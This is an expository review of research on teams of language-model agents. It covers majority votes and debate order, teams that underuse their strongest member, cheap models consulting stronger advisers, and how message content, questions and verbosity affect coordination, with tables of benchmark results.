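Speaking first can be an advantage even when nobody has private information. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, studied debates in which one strong agent and two copies of a weaker model answer the same multiple-choice question. The agents speak in a fixed order for four rounds, then the majority of their final answers decides the result. The researchers tested ten combinations of seven models, including GPT-4o mini with Gemini 3 Flash, on about 800 questions in science, mathematics and other subjects.

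When the strong agent spoke after the two weak ones instead of before them, accuracy was lower and the strong agent had less influence on the outcome. Xu and colleagues measured influence on questions where the strong and weak models gave different answers when working alone. They counted how often the debate ended with each side's answer, leaving out debates that ended with a third answer.

Only the first agent to speak answers without reading anyone else's answer. If the weak agents go first, the strong one joins a discussion that may already contain two wrong answers with arguments for them, and it needs at least one of those agents to change its vote. The position of the text alone doesn't seem to explain why speaking first matters. Xu and colleagues point to an earlier experiment that rearranged answers the agents had written independently, and there the later answers had more influence.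 In a live debate, the early answers also shape what later speakers write.

A strong agent in a debate loses no facts by going first, unlike the opener in a split puzzle, so there is less reason to let it wait. If it has to speak last, telling it to be less agreeable can make up for some of the disadvantage. When Xu and colleagues did this, the strong agent regained some of its influence and the debates became more accurate.

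## Whether a group makes use of its best member

In a debate, the members only need to recognise who is right and adopt that answer. They don't need to pass each other facts, as they would in a maze. The usual standard for carrying is the strongest member's solo score, because a user could always run that model alone. A group could beat that score, since the task is disjunctive and different members may be right on different questions.

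### One strong voter and two weak ones

Suppose one model is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three vote, and the group is right if at least two of them are. This happens in two ways:

- The strong model and at least one weak model are right: 0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) = 0.756.
- The strong model is wrong and both weak models are right: 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.036.

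The group therefore scores 79.2%, almost 11 points below the strong model alone, even though at least one member has the right answer 98.4% of the time.

The weak voters only change the result when both of them go against the strong one. If *s* and *w* are the success rates of the strong and weak models, they correct an error with probability (1 − *s*)*w*² and spoil a right answer with probability *s*(1 − *w*)². Their votes help on balance only if:

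(*w* ÷ (1 − *w*))² > *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

Here the left side is 2.25 and the right side is 9. The weak models would each have to be right more than 75% of the time to be worth giving a vote.

The result also depends on whether the weak models make the same mistakes. If they always succeed and fail together, their answer wins every vote and the group scores 60%. If they never fail on the same question, at least one of them agrees with the strong model whenever it is right, and the group scores 92%.

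### Teams that discuss before they vote

Discussion can improve on a plain vote if the weak members change their minds. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested this with teams of four different models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The members first answered alone, then discussed the question for four rounds, speaking in a random order, and voted.

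The researchers chose models of unequal ability for each team. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, GPT-5 scored 29% alone, while Claude Opus 4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 12.5% and 15%.

| Benchmark | Strongest member alone | Vote without discussion | Vote after discussion | Same, with the expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
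| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 83% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 73% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 44% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 14% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 61% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

A plain vote did worse than the strongest member on every benchmark, and on Humanity's Last Exam it scored half as high as GPT-5. Discussion recovered nearly all of that loss. On four of the five benchmarks, teams that discussed their answers scored within two points of their strongest member, which is well within the margin of error for 100 questions. On MATH-500, they scored 10.5 points lower.

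These results are better than the paper's headline figure suggests. Pappu and colleagues report that teams fall short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, but they define "best member" as whichever member does best on each question. That standard is the last column of the table, and no single model reaches it. For Humanity's Last Exam, the loss is (47.5 − 28) ÷ 47.5, or 41%, by that standard, but one percentage point when measured against GPT-5.

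The abstract also says the loss occurs "even when explicitly told who the expert is", but the 41.1% comes from teams that weren't told. For teams that were, the same calculation gives losses of 3.7% to 24.2%.

Naming the expert helped on every benchmark except MMLU Pro. The researchers used the correct answers to identify the expert on each question, so these teams had a hint that no model working alone gets. A team that copied the named member's answers would have matched the score in the last column. On Humanity's Last Exam that score was 47.5%, but the teams reached 36%, so they must often have rejected a right answer from the member they had good reason to trust.

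### Compromise between the expert and the rest

The losses were larger in three exercises that psychologists designed for human groups. In two of them, a team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire at sea. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student president. The score is the total distance between the team's ranking and the correct one, so a lower score is better.

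Here, Pappu and colleagues made one agent the expert by giving it the relevant information, such as the official reasons for each item's usefulness, not by using a better model. They used only Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024.

| Exercise | One expert alone | Team of four experts | One expert and three others | Same, with the expert named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
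| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 19.1 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

Four experts did about as well as one, so discussion itself did little harm. Errors grew when three members lacked the expert's information, and naming the expert gave a clear benefit only in the election. Earlier research cited in the paper found that human groups do match their expert once they know who it is.

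The transcripts suggest that this happens because agents compromise with the expert instead of deferring to it. In one conversation about the Moon, some agents wanted to move a portable heating unit up the list. The expert objected that the crew would be on the sunlit side and that their suits already controlled the temperature. Another agent agreed that these points were valid, but then proposed eighth place as a compromise.

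Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label such moves in 30 conversations per exercise, and two people who checked a sample agreed with 94% of its labels. Teams that compromised more fell further short of their expert, with correlations of 0.55 for the Moon exercise and 0.69 for the election. The shortfall was smaller when the others deferred to the expert (−0.44 and −0.68) and larger when the expert gave way (0.58 and 0.61). The correlations for the exercise at sea had the same signs but were not significant.

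These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the errors. A team whose members disagree more at the start has more to compromise about and may do worse anyway. The researchers suspect that training models to be agreeable is partly to blame, but they didn't compare the models with versions that lacked this training.

Stricter instructions helped. An automated search for the best wording produced a prompt that told agents the safest strategy was to copy the expert's ranking exactly. With that prompt, the error in the Moon exercise fell from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone.

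In all three exercises, teams diluted the expert's view more as they grew from two members to eight, and the shortfall grew with it. But this dilution also protects a team from a bad member. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the group, the results barely changed. Deferring to one member is therefore a good policy only when the group has reliable evidence of who the expert is.

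### Four models that propose and vote

*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result for groups. The study used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models in September 2025. At any point, an agent could propose an answer or vote for an existing one. A new proposal cancelled the vote so that everyone could reconsider. The agent whose answer received the most votes then read all the other answers and wrote the final one.

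| Benchmark | Weakest model alone | Strongest model alone | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 68.2% (Claude) | 85.9% (Gemini) | 87.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 63.6% (Claude) | 87.4% (GPT-5) | 88.0% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 62.8% (Claude) | 69.6% (Gemini) | 68.3% |

The researchers compared the group with each model using McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. If the two were equally good, each should get about half of these questions right. Against the strongest model, the *p*-values were 0.63, 0.80 and 0.63, which give no evidence that the group was better or worse. Against Claude, the *p*-value was below 0.004 on all three benchmarks.

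So the group fully carried Claude but didn't clearly improve on its best member. A group may still be useful to someone who doesn't know which model to pick, because it scored at or near the top on all three benchmarks. Gemini had the highest solo score on two of them but was more than 20 points behind GPT-5 on IFEval.

On GPQA Diamond, at least one agent had the right answer 95.5% of the time, eight percentage points more often than the group did. One question the group missed asked how many of six stars a particular telescope instrument could detect. Claude correctly answered two, the other three agents answered three, and the group adopted Gemini's answer. Tian and colleagues think Gemini's detailed analysis won the others over, and a long but wrong argument can sway a group in this way. On another question, Claude corrected its answer after noticing that the other agents disagreed with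 each other, and the group adopted the corrected answer.

Small changes to the voting rules affected who won. When agents could see which model had written each answer, GPT-5 voted for itself more often (88% of the time, up from 81%) and won 41% of the questions instead of 30%. Ties rose from 14% to 23%. When agents could see the votes already cast, the answer that received the first vote won 68% of the time, up from 54%. An early vote from a weak model could therefore do more harm if the other agents can see it.

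### Members that keep their own answers

*AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lets agents help each other without having to agree. Several agents work on the same question in parallel. When an agent's context reaches 64,000 tokens, a small separate model condenses what the agent has found, tried and ruled out into a note for a shared hub. The other agents can use these notes to decide whose work to look at more closely, then ask the hub for details. Each agent continues its own search and gives its own answer.

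The researchers tested this in May 2026 on 100 questions from BrowseComp, which asks for obscure facts that take many web searches to find. They started with Qwen3.5-35B and added DeepSeek-v4-Flash, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5 one at a time. On a larger sample of the same benchmark, Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek had scored 36%, 43.5% and 56% alone, and Kimi's published score is 61%. In the full team of four, every model did better than it had alone, the weaker ones by more than ten points and Kimi by a few.

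The strongest model was therefore not held back, but its gain may have little to do with its partners being different models. When two copies of DeepSeek shared notes and the more confident copy's answer counted as the team's, they scored 71%, compared with 56% for one copy. Hu and colleagues report no results for a team of Kimi copies, which might have gained even more.

Even if each agent keeps its own answer, the system must still choose one for the user. It picks the answer from the agent that reports the most confidence, but this rule sometimes missed a correct answer that was among the candidates.

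In one run, three agents had to find the founding year of a nineteenth-century shop in Shanghai. One agent failed to identify the shop, but in its notes it listed the shops it had rejected and why, and suggested looking for an early seller of foreign cloth. A teammate followed the suggestion and found the right year, 1853. The other two agents still gave wrong answers.

In another run, the notes misled the team. The question gave eight clues about a building, and the correct answer was Fort Henry. The agents found a Texas prison that matched one unusual clue, and their notes recorded both the match and several clues it failed. The final agent read that the prison probably didn't fit, but gave it as the answer because it reasoned that the prison was the closest match.

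Accuracy also depended on how much text each agent accumulated before the hub condensed it. With two copies of Qwen, accuracy peaked at 58% when the limit was 32,000 tokens and fell to 36% at 128,000, no better than one Qwen working alone.

### When the right answer survives

These cases differ in whether the members have to converge, and on what. Agents with opposing rankings can compromise on one in between, which moves them away from the expert without anyone noticing an error. Multiple-choice questions don't allow such a compromise, which may be why the teams in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* lost so much more in the ranking exercises than on most benchmarks, though the models in the ranking exercises were also older. In *AgentFugue*, a weak member can mislead a strong one but can't outvote it.

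Groups of models, like human groups, also make better use of their best member when answers are easy to check. A weak model that could never have found the Shanghai shop can still read the page that gives its founding year. Many of the instructions in IFEval are easy to check against a finished text, and the group did about as well as GPT-5 on that benchmark even though two of its four members scored more than 20 points lower.

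But whether a team can check an answer depends on how capable its members are. Mathematical solutions can be checked in principle, yet discussion added only two points to the plain vote on MATH-500. That team was GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and perhaps the weaker models couldn't tell a correct solution from one that was plausible but wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the team's models were much more capable, discussion doubled the score.

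Finally, a group has more to gain when its members fail on different questions. If the four models' errors on MATH-500 had been independent, at least one model would have been right on about 96% of the problems. The actual figure was 79%, so the models often failed on the same problems. The same applies to the group of leading models on GPQA Diamond. Three of them scored about 85% alone, and a majority vote among three such models with independent errors would be right 94% of the time, but the group reached 87.4%. This group also had a much easier task than a team with one expert, since most of its voters were already good.

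### Extra attempts for the weakest agent

When a team's weakest agent limits the result, another option is to improve that agent. *Weak-Link Optimization for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Collaboration* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method for this. In its basic system, four agents in turn gather information, interpret the problem, plan the reasoning and write the solution. Each works from the previous agent's output, so one bad step can ruin the result.

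The method gives each agent *i* a weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub>, an estimate of how much it contributes on that kind of task. A search algorithm finds good weights from a few sample problems, and a small neural network predicts them for new tasks. The system then divides *B* extra attempts among the agents:

extra attempts for agent *i* = *B* × e<sup>τ(1 − *w*<sub>*i*</sub>)</sup> ÷ Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>τ(1 − *w*<sub>*j*</sub>)</sup>

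The result is rounded, and with a larger τ, the weakest agents get more of the attempts. With *B* = 8 and τ = 5, agents with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would get 1, 1, 2 and 4 extra attempts. Another agent picks each agent's best attempt and passes it on.

With GPT-4o in every role, the average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose from 77.4% to 82.2%. But giving every agent one extra attempt raised it to 80.0%, so more than half of the gain came from trying again rather than from finding the weakest agent. Giving two extra attempts to each of the two weakest agents raised it to 80.9%.

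The weak agent here is a role in the chain, not a weaker model. The results support using more compute on the weakest step, but they don't show whether extra attempts would make a weak model match a strong one, or whether using a better model for that step would be cheaper.

### A strong adviser for a cheaper model

Some systems have a cheap model do all the work but let it consult a strong one. Anthropic released a tool for this in April 2026. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 alone scored 19.7% on BrowseComp, and 41.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 as its adviser. The pair scored 29% lower than Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone but cost 85% less.

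According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation, the weaker model only decides when to ask for advice, and the server then sends the adviser the full record of the work so far. The adviser therefore doesn't depend on the weaker model to describe the situation, which removes the main difficulty of the split mazes and puzzles.

Anthropic's figures don't isolate the effect of advice very well. With Opus as its adviser, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 points higher on a multilingual programming benchmark and cost 11.9% less per task. But Sonnet had extended thinking on when it worked alone and off when it had an adviser, and only the advised version used a special prompt. The lower cost may come partly from turning off extended thinking.

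Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, ran a more careful test in October. Gemini 3 Flash did the work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could give advice up to four times per task. A separate controller, ARIA, decided when to consult Pro, instead of Flash deciding for itself. ARIA based each decision on how far the work had got, whether the latest output contained an error, and whether Flash had already received advice. These facts combine into only 24 situations. For each one, ARIA learned from practice tasks whether consulting raised the chance of success by enough to justify its cost.

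| Benchmark | Flash alone | Flash with advice | Pro alone | Share of the gap closed | Cost compared with Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 18.0% | 48.0% | 62.0% | 0.68 | 48% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 21.3% | 34.7% | 51.3% | 0.44 | 41% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 72.5% | 93.3% | 98.3% | 0.81 | 35% |

The share in this table uses solo scores because neither model has a natural self-play score in this arrangement. Sowietzki and colleagues don't test Flash with a second Flash as its adviser, which would be a useful comparison because a fresh look at the work may help no matter which model provides it. They also ran Flash at low reasoning effort and Pro at high effort, so part of the gap reflects effort rather than the models themselves.

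The timing of the advice Flash received made a large difference on the software bugs. ARIA solved 48% of the tasks with an average of 2.8 consultations per task. A version that consulted at random moments used nearly as many (2.5) but solved only 28%. A version that consulted at every opportunity until it had used up its four consultations solved 34%. Raising its limit to ten increased this to 55%, so plentiful advice could make up for poor timing, at a higher cost. On the customer-service tasks, however, the higher limit lowered the success rate.

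The best moments to consult also differed between benchmarks. ARIA placed more than half of its consultations just before Flash submitted its work on the software bugs, but 82% in the middle of the task on the customer-service benchmark.

Language models seem to be poor judges of when they need help. When the system's coordinating agent decided when to consult Pro, it did so less than once every two tasks on the software bugs, usually late, and solved 29% of them. Anthropic found a similar weakness in Haiku 4.5, whose success rate rose by about seven points when it was reminded early on that it had not yet consulted its adviser. The same reminder didn't help Sonnet. Where a model normally waited until at least its seventh turn to ask, a reminder on the second turn was associated with a drop of three to four points.

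An adviser can also be trained on the past failures of the agent it serves, as *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes. On 220 financial research questions, advice raised one agent's score from 52.9% to 56.6% and its cost per question from $0.93 to $1.14. Running the same agent at high effort without advice gave a similar score, 56.0%, but cost $1.81 per question.

### Planning once or advising throughout

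The strong model can instead write a plan at the start and leave the rest to its partner. In *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for such pairs, a weak planner lowered scores more than a weak executor, the model that carries out the plan. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the planner, pairs scored about 30%, whether the executor was another copy or the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner and 2.0 Flash as the executor, the score was about 50%. In the bomb game, by contrast, the model that acted mattered more, probably because the Defuser also had to describe what it saw.

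A good plan is not always enough, though. When Sowietzki and colleagues let Flash consult Pro only at the start, Flash fixed 24% of the software bugs, half as many as with ARIA. It scored 70% on the customer-service tasks, slightly lower than with no advice. Pro's initial advice could not account for problems that appeared only during the work.

Mixed pairs can also gain because different models suit different jobs. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash as web agents in every combination of planner and executor. Mixed pairs generally did better than two copies of one model. This is better evidence that the models have complementary strengths than that a strong model can carry a weak one.

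### Advice that the weaker model ignores

A model can fail to act on even well-timed advice. Sowietzki and colleagues had a language model sort the failed runs by their main cause and checked a sample against human judgements. When Flash worked alone on the software bugs, 86% of its failures came from poor checking of the result. With ARIA, this fell to 34%, while 58% came from Flash not acting on relevant advice it had received.

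ARIA left far fewer failures overall, and a model can ignore advice only if it gets some, so the higher share of ignored advice doesn't mean that advice made Flash worse. But that share does limit what better timing can achieve. Flash ignored advice in about 45 of the 78 failed runs. If it had acted on the advice and succeeded in only half of those runs, the pair would have scored slightly higher than Pro alone.

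Flash ignored advice most often just before submitting its work, which is also when ARIA consulted Pro most often. Following advice at that point may require redoing much of the task, and guidance can also overload a weaker model. On the customer-service tasks, Flash ignored less than 7% of the advice.

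## When saying more helps

Verbosity is how much text an agent sends its partner. Researchers measure it in words, characters or tokens, per message or per conversation. They have to measure separately how much the text helps the team, because advice that the partner ignores makes a conversation longer without helping.

Verbosity and the number of turns can move in opposite directions. When Sun and colleagues gave pairs of agents stricter instructions for their split puzzles, the average conversation had fewer turns (15.9, down from 18.2) but more characters (11,246, up from 7,854).

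It is also different from density, the amount of information in a given length of text. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one agent sends another a manual with 64 yes-or-no entries. The manual takes 460 tokens as a numbered list, but only about 30 as a string of hexadecimal digits, each of which stands for four entries.

The effects of hidden reasoning, which a model writes before it replies and its partner never sees, are harder to separate from those of verbosity. In the survival game ALEM, Tessera and colleagues reduced the reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its messages shrank from 132 characters to 53, and its teams' coordination reward fell from 17.5% to 9.7% of the maximum. The shorter messages may have caused some of the drop, but Gemini was also reasoning less. When the researchers turned off reasoning in Gemma 4 31B, its messages stayed about the same length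 (98 characters, down from 104), but its coordination reward fell from 8.8% to 5.5%.

Other researchers have changed what agents are able to say, or left the choice to them. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, controlled whether each agent could ask questions or volunteer facts. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, gave agents a message board and let them decide whether to use it. None of these experiments simply told agents to write more, and almost all of them used equal partners:

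| Study | What the researchers varied | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Tessera and colleagues | Whether agents could send messages; separately, how much they reasoned | Equal (three copies of a model) |
| Sun and colleagues | Instructions about what a conversation must contain | Equal (two copies) |
| Chu and Shen | The format of messages, a limit on their length, and who spoke first | Equal (copies) |
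| Peng and colleagues | Whether each agent could ask, tell, do both or do neither | Same underlying model, sometimes with unequal abilities to communicate |
| Eichhorn and colleagues | Whether a message board existed, and how useful the other agents' data could be | Equal (five copies) |

### Teams that cannot send messages

An ALEM agent can normally send its two teammates up to 400 characters at every step. When Tessera and colleagues removed this channel on the Hard setting, coordination reward fell from 17.5% to 5.3% for Gemini and from 8.8% to 3.8% for Gemma. Base reward, which one agent can usually earn alone, changed much less, falling from 13.8% to 11.6% for Gemini and rising from 7.3% to 8.3% for Gemma.

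The agents could still see where nearby teammates were and how healthy they were. What they lost was mostly information about what the others intended to do. The researchers had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, label 2,375 messages from all three difficulty settings without telling it which model had written them:

| What the message does | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes or refers to a target for several agents | 39.1% | 30.6% |
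| Tells a particular teammate what to do | 41.1% | 31.1% |
| Coordinates when to act | 35.7% | 21.7% |

On the Hard setting alone, only the difference in timing was clear. Timing is probably the most valuable of the three in this game because many joint tasks fail unless the agents act in the same step.

Extra words can help teammates coordinate. In one game, a Gemini agent named a tree, gave each of the three agents a side to stand on, and told them to wait until everyone was ready. In a game with reduced reasoning, a Gemini agent wrote only "Moving to tree at 27,23 for 3-agent gather" about a tree at the same coordinates. The shorter message gave teammates the target but not where to stand or when to strike.

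Agents also need to know what they have to agree on. In another test, Gemma teams could send messages and had a full guide to the basic game, but they didn't have the rules for joint actions or the cues that mark which targets need them. Those teams earned 0.7% of the coordination reward, compared with 8.8% with the rules and cues.

These results show that the teams needed some messages, but not that longer ones would have been better. Gemini wrote more than Gemma and coordinated better, but it was also the more capable model. Fewer than 2% of either model's messages contained a question, so the agents mostly announced plans and gave orders. Messages like these are less likely to be enough when each partner has facts that the other can't see.

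### Four parts of a successful conversation

Sun and colleagues collected 700 descriptions of failures and grouped them into four stages to find out where conversations about split puzzles go wrong. They use "grounding" more narrowly than usual, to mean that agents don't make facts up.

| Stage | What it requires | Example on a split map |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Every claim comes from something one of the agents can see | An agent reports a wall that its map really shows |
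| Querying | An agent asks its partner for a specific fact | It asks whether square (3,3) is open |
| Integration | An agent sets out both partners' facts together before the pair settles on an answer | It lists the walls from both maps, then proposes a route |
| Re-derivation | The partner works through the answer again before accepting it | It checks each square of the route against the walls |

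A long message can fail at any of these stages. In one conversation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an agent wrote a "combined map" before its partner had shared any coordinates. It had swapped the rows and columns of its own map, so several walls were in the wrong place. The partner corrected the coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the pair planned its route around the misplaced walls.

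In another case, a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked a good question, and its partner drew a complete map from both halves. The map marked square (3,4) as a wall, but the route below it went through (3,4) and described the square as open. The partner submitted the route in the same message, so the copy that had asked the question had no chance to notice the contradiction.

Two copies of GPT-4o mini said too little in a logic puzzle where each held six clues. They took turns announcing one clue per message, never asked for anything, and stopped after seven messages with one of twelve details right.

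A language model checked every conversation for the four stages. Of the failures, 67% lacked at least two stages and 13% had all four. Some of this is unsurprising, since a pair that invents a fact will usually get the answer wrong. A better test is whether telling agents to follow the stages improves their performance.

### Instructions that make agents check

Sun and colleagues wrote one instruction for each stage:

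- **Grounding:** give the source of every value, and leave assumptions out of the final answer.
- **Querying:** ask one specific question in the second message.
- **Integration:** write out the combined facts before proposing an answer.
- **Re-derivation:** show the recalculation before the pair finishes. A bare "I agree" doesn't count.

All four together recovered 38.3% of the collaboration tax, with a margin of error of 14 points. The researchers then left out one instruction at a time, so a low figure in the table means that the missing instruction mattered:

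| Instructions | Spatial | Relational | Constraint | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 27.1% | 41.4% | 52.5% | 38.3% |
| Without grounding | 37.3% | −2.4% | 45.6% | 27.7% |
| Without querying | 12.1% | 18.4% | 28.2% | 18.4% |
| Without integration | 30.3% | 27.5% | 55.2% | 36.3% |
| Without re-derivation | 2.3% | 2.8% | 29.4% | 9.9% |

The paper concludes that the bottleneck is re-derivation for spatial puzzles, grounding for relational ones and querying for constraint ones. Only the spatial bottleneck stands out. On relational puzzles, leaving out re-derivation hurt almost as much as leaving out grounding, and on constraint puzzles it hurt almost as much as leaving out querying. The margins of error are also wide, up to 38 points for relational puzzles. If an agent has room for only one of these steps, re-deriving the answer to check it looks like the safest choice.

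The integration instruction made little difference, although integration was the best single predictor of success when agents had no special instructions. Perhaps agents combine the facts anyway when they have to cite their sources and redo the calculation.

The instructions also made the conversations 43% longer in characters, but the added length probably doesn't explain the gain, because leaving out different instructions had such different effects. The study doesn't rule this out, though, since it has no control in which agents write equally long messages without the extra checks. Length is also a poor guide to how well a pair is doing in ordinary conversations, because struggling pairs tend to keep talking. Conversations that reached the limit of 50 exchanges scored 0.242 on average, compared with 0.644 for those that ended normally.

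The size of the gain is uncertain too. The paper's main results show an average improvement of 0.079 in the score, but its comparison of conversation lengths shows a rise of only 0.037, from 0.402 to 0.439. The starting score of 0.402 is well below the average of about 0.62 for all eleven models in self-play, so that comparison probably relied on weaker models. Stronger models lose less to begin with, so they may also gain less.

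The researchers tested the instructions only on pairs of equal partners. In a mixed pair, a strong model could ask the questions, combine the facts and recheck the answer, so the weaker model might need only the grounding instruction.

### Sending facts instead of conclusions

Chu and Shen ask what a message has to contain. It must hold enough information for the decision, which they call sufficiency. The sender must also pick out the relevant facts (selection), and the receiver must draw the right conclusion from them (utilization).

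Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. The two types are equally likely, and the delivery doesn't depend on the order. If asked how likely the connectors are to match, each agent correctly answers 50%, whatever it has seen. These answers don't help a reader work out whether the connectors match, but the reader could tell for certain if each agent named the connector it knows about.

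Chu and Shen measure what probability reports lose in this way:

loss = *H*(*Y* | *S*, *P*) − *H*(*Y* | *S*, *U*)

Here *Y* is the outcome, *S* is what everyone knows, *P* is the set of exact probability reports, and *U* is the private evidence behind them. *H* is conditional entropy, the uncertainty about *Y* that remains given what is known. In the connector example, one bit of uncertainty remains if the agents share only their reports, and none remains if they share their evidence. The reports therefore omit everything the evidence would reveal about *Y*, even though neither agent made a mistake.

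Probabilities are enough when each agent has an independent clue to the same fact. Suppose a machine is as likely to be faulty as not, and two agents each have a sensor that is right 70% of the time. If both sensors signal a fault, each agent reports a 70% chance of a fault, or odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying the odds gives 49 to 9, or about 84%, which is what someone with both readings would conclude.

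The experiment used a harder version of the connector problem, in which the product also needed a high enough capacity and temperature rating. With probability reports, teams judged 44 of 60 orders correctly (73%). When a simple program passed on the specifications and a model read them, the model judged all 60 correctly. The results were the same for Qwen3.5 9B, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 E4B. The probability reports were barely more accurate than always answering "incompatible", which would be right 72% of the time. Connectors match in half of all possible combinations, and each rating is high enough in three quarters, so only 18 of the 64 combinations are compatible.

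Sending the facts sometimes takes fewer tokens. In a sensor task with three agents, the readings took 24 tokens and the probability reports about 34. When the facts take more room, cutting them can cause errors. Under a limit of 64 tokens, agents that discussed the orders in turn left out the required temperature in 46 of 60 conversations with Qwen3.5 9B and in 40 of 60 with Qwen3.5 27B. In all 17 errors the two models made in these discussions, a needed fact was missing, and the same model judged the order correctly when it had all the facts.

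### Asking before telling

A sender may also not know which facts its partner needs. Chu and Shen tested this with manuals of 16 or 64 error codes, each marked as needing service or not. One agent had the manual and another knew which code had come up. With a limit of 64 tokens, the first agent could send only a few numbered entries, and it had to choose them without knowing the code:

| Who chose the entries | Entries sent | Needed entry arrived | Correct answers |
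|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2.8 on average | 10 of 100 | 66 of 100 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4.9 on average | 19 of 100 | 69 of 100 |
| A program that sent as many as would fit | 7 | 29 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

(A guess is right about half the time, which is why the last column is so much higher than the one before it.)

When the sender is guessing what its partner needs, a longer message is more likely to include it, but a question works much better. When the second agent gave the code first, both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly, and Qwen3.5 27B's messages averaged 28 tokens, compared with 61 for the program. In theory, a sender that must be ready for any question about 64 entries needs roughly 64 bits, whereas the question takes 6 bits and the answer takes 1. In the mazes, o3's opening message had a similar advantage because it asked about particular squares.

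Asking first took three calls to the model instead of one, and Qwen3.5 27B processed about 12,200 tokens per case instead of 4,700, most of which its partner never saw. The advantage of asking first disappeared when a program packed the whole manual into hexadecimal digits. This encoding fitted within the limit and gave the right answer in all 50 cases tested.

But packing the text more tightly can make it harder to use. With 1,024 entries, the hexadecimal manual still fitted into 256 tokens, but Qwen3.5 27B answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 when the researchers raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 tokens to 32,768. The message was complete both times, so the improvement came from the extra hidden reasoning.

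An agent also has to ask the question. Gemma 4 E4B, the smallest model, failed to pass on the code in 32 of 50 conversations, usually because it sent an empty message. It got 35 cases right, compared with 37 when the program sent entries blindly. In the 16 cases where both the code and the needed entry arrived, it was always right.

### Partners that can only ask or only tell

Peng and colleagues tested what happens when one partner can communicate in ways that the other can't. Two agents sit on opposite sides of a table and must put four to six objects into the correct bins. Each can reach only its own side and the middle, and each knows only some of the rules for where the objects go. Moving an object, asking a question and sharing a rule each take a turn.

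The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, for different kinds of communication. An agent that "asks" can also answer questions but can't volunteer a rule, while one that "tells" can volunteer rules but can't ask for any. In all the results below, software filtered out moves that broke the game's rules or contradicted what the agent knew.

| First agent | Second agent | Games completed |
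|---|---|---|
| Asks and tells | Asks and tells | 89.3% |
| Asks | Asks | 82.7% |
| Tells | Tells | 65.3% |
| Silent | Silent | 94.3% |
| Asks and tells | Asks | 78.7% |
| Asks and tells | Silent | 78.7% |
| Asks and tells | Tells | 67.3% |
| Tells | Asks | 41.0% |

The worst-performing pair could pass information in only one direction. One agent could ask for its partner's rules but couldn't volunteer its own, and its partner couldn't ask for them. Pairing an agent that could both ask and tell with one that could only tell worked little better than pairing two that could only tell. Since the partners ran on the same model, a difference in what they could say was enough to hold the pair back, even when their general ability was the same.

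Questions also made the answers more useful. Before the researchers added the filter, 79% of the rules shared by agents that could only tell were redundant, as were 60% of those from agents that could both tell and ask. When agents shared rules only on request, the figure was below 1%. An agent answering a question doesn't have to guess what its partner already knows, because the question shows what is missing.

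The silent pair is a serious counterexample, since it completed more games than any pair that talked. Its agents tried moves until they found ones that worked. They acted without writing out any reasoning first, and silent agents that did reason completed only 54.3% of games. The silent pair's success also depended on the game allowing mistakes. A rejected placement uses up a turn, whereas a step into a wall ends the maze experiment immediately.

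In games with 30 people, agents that could ask questions and share information succeeded 92% of the time and silent agents 91%, in nearly the same number of steps. But talking replaced some of the failed attempts. Games with the silent agent had 3.6 rejected placements per game, against 1.9 with the talking agent, and people found the silent agent's behaviour more confusing.

### Models that choose to talk

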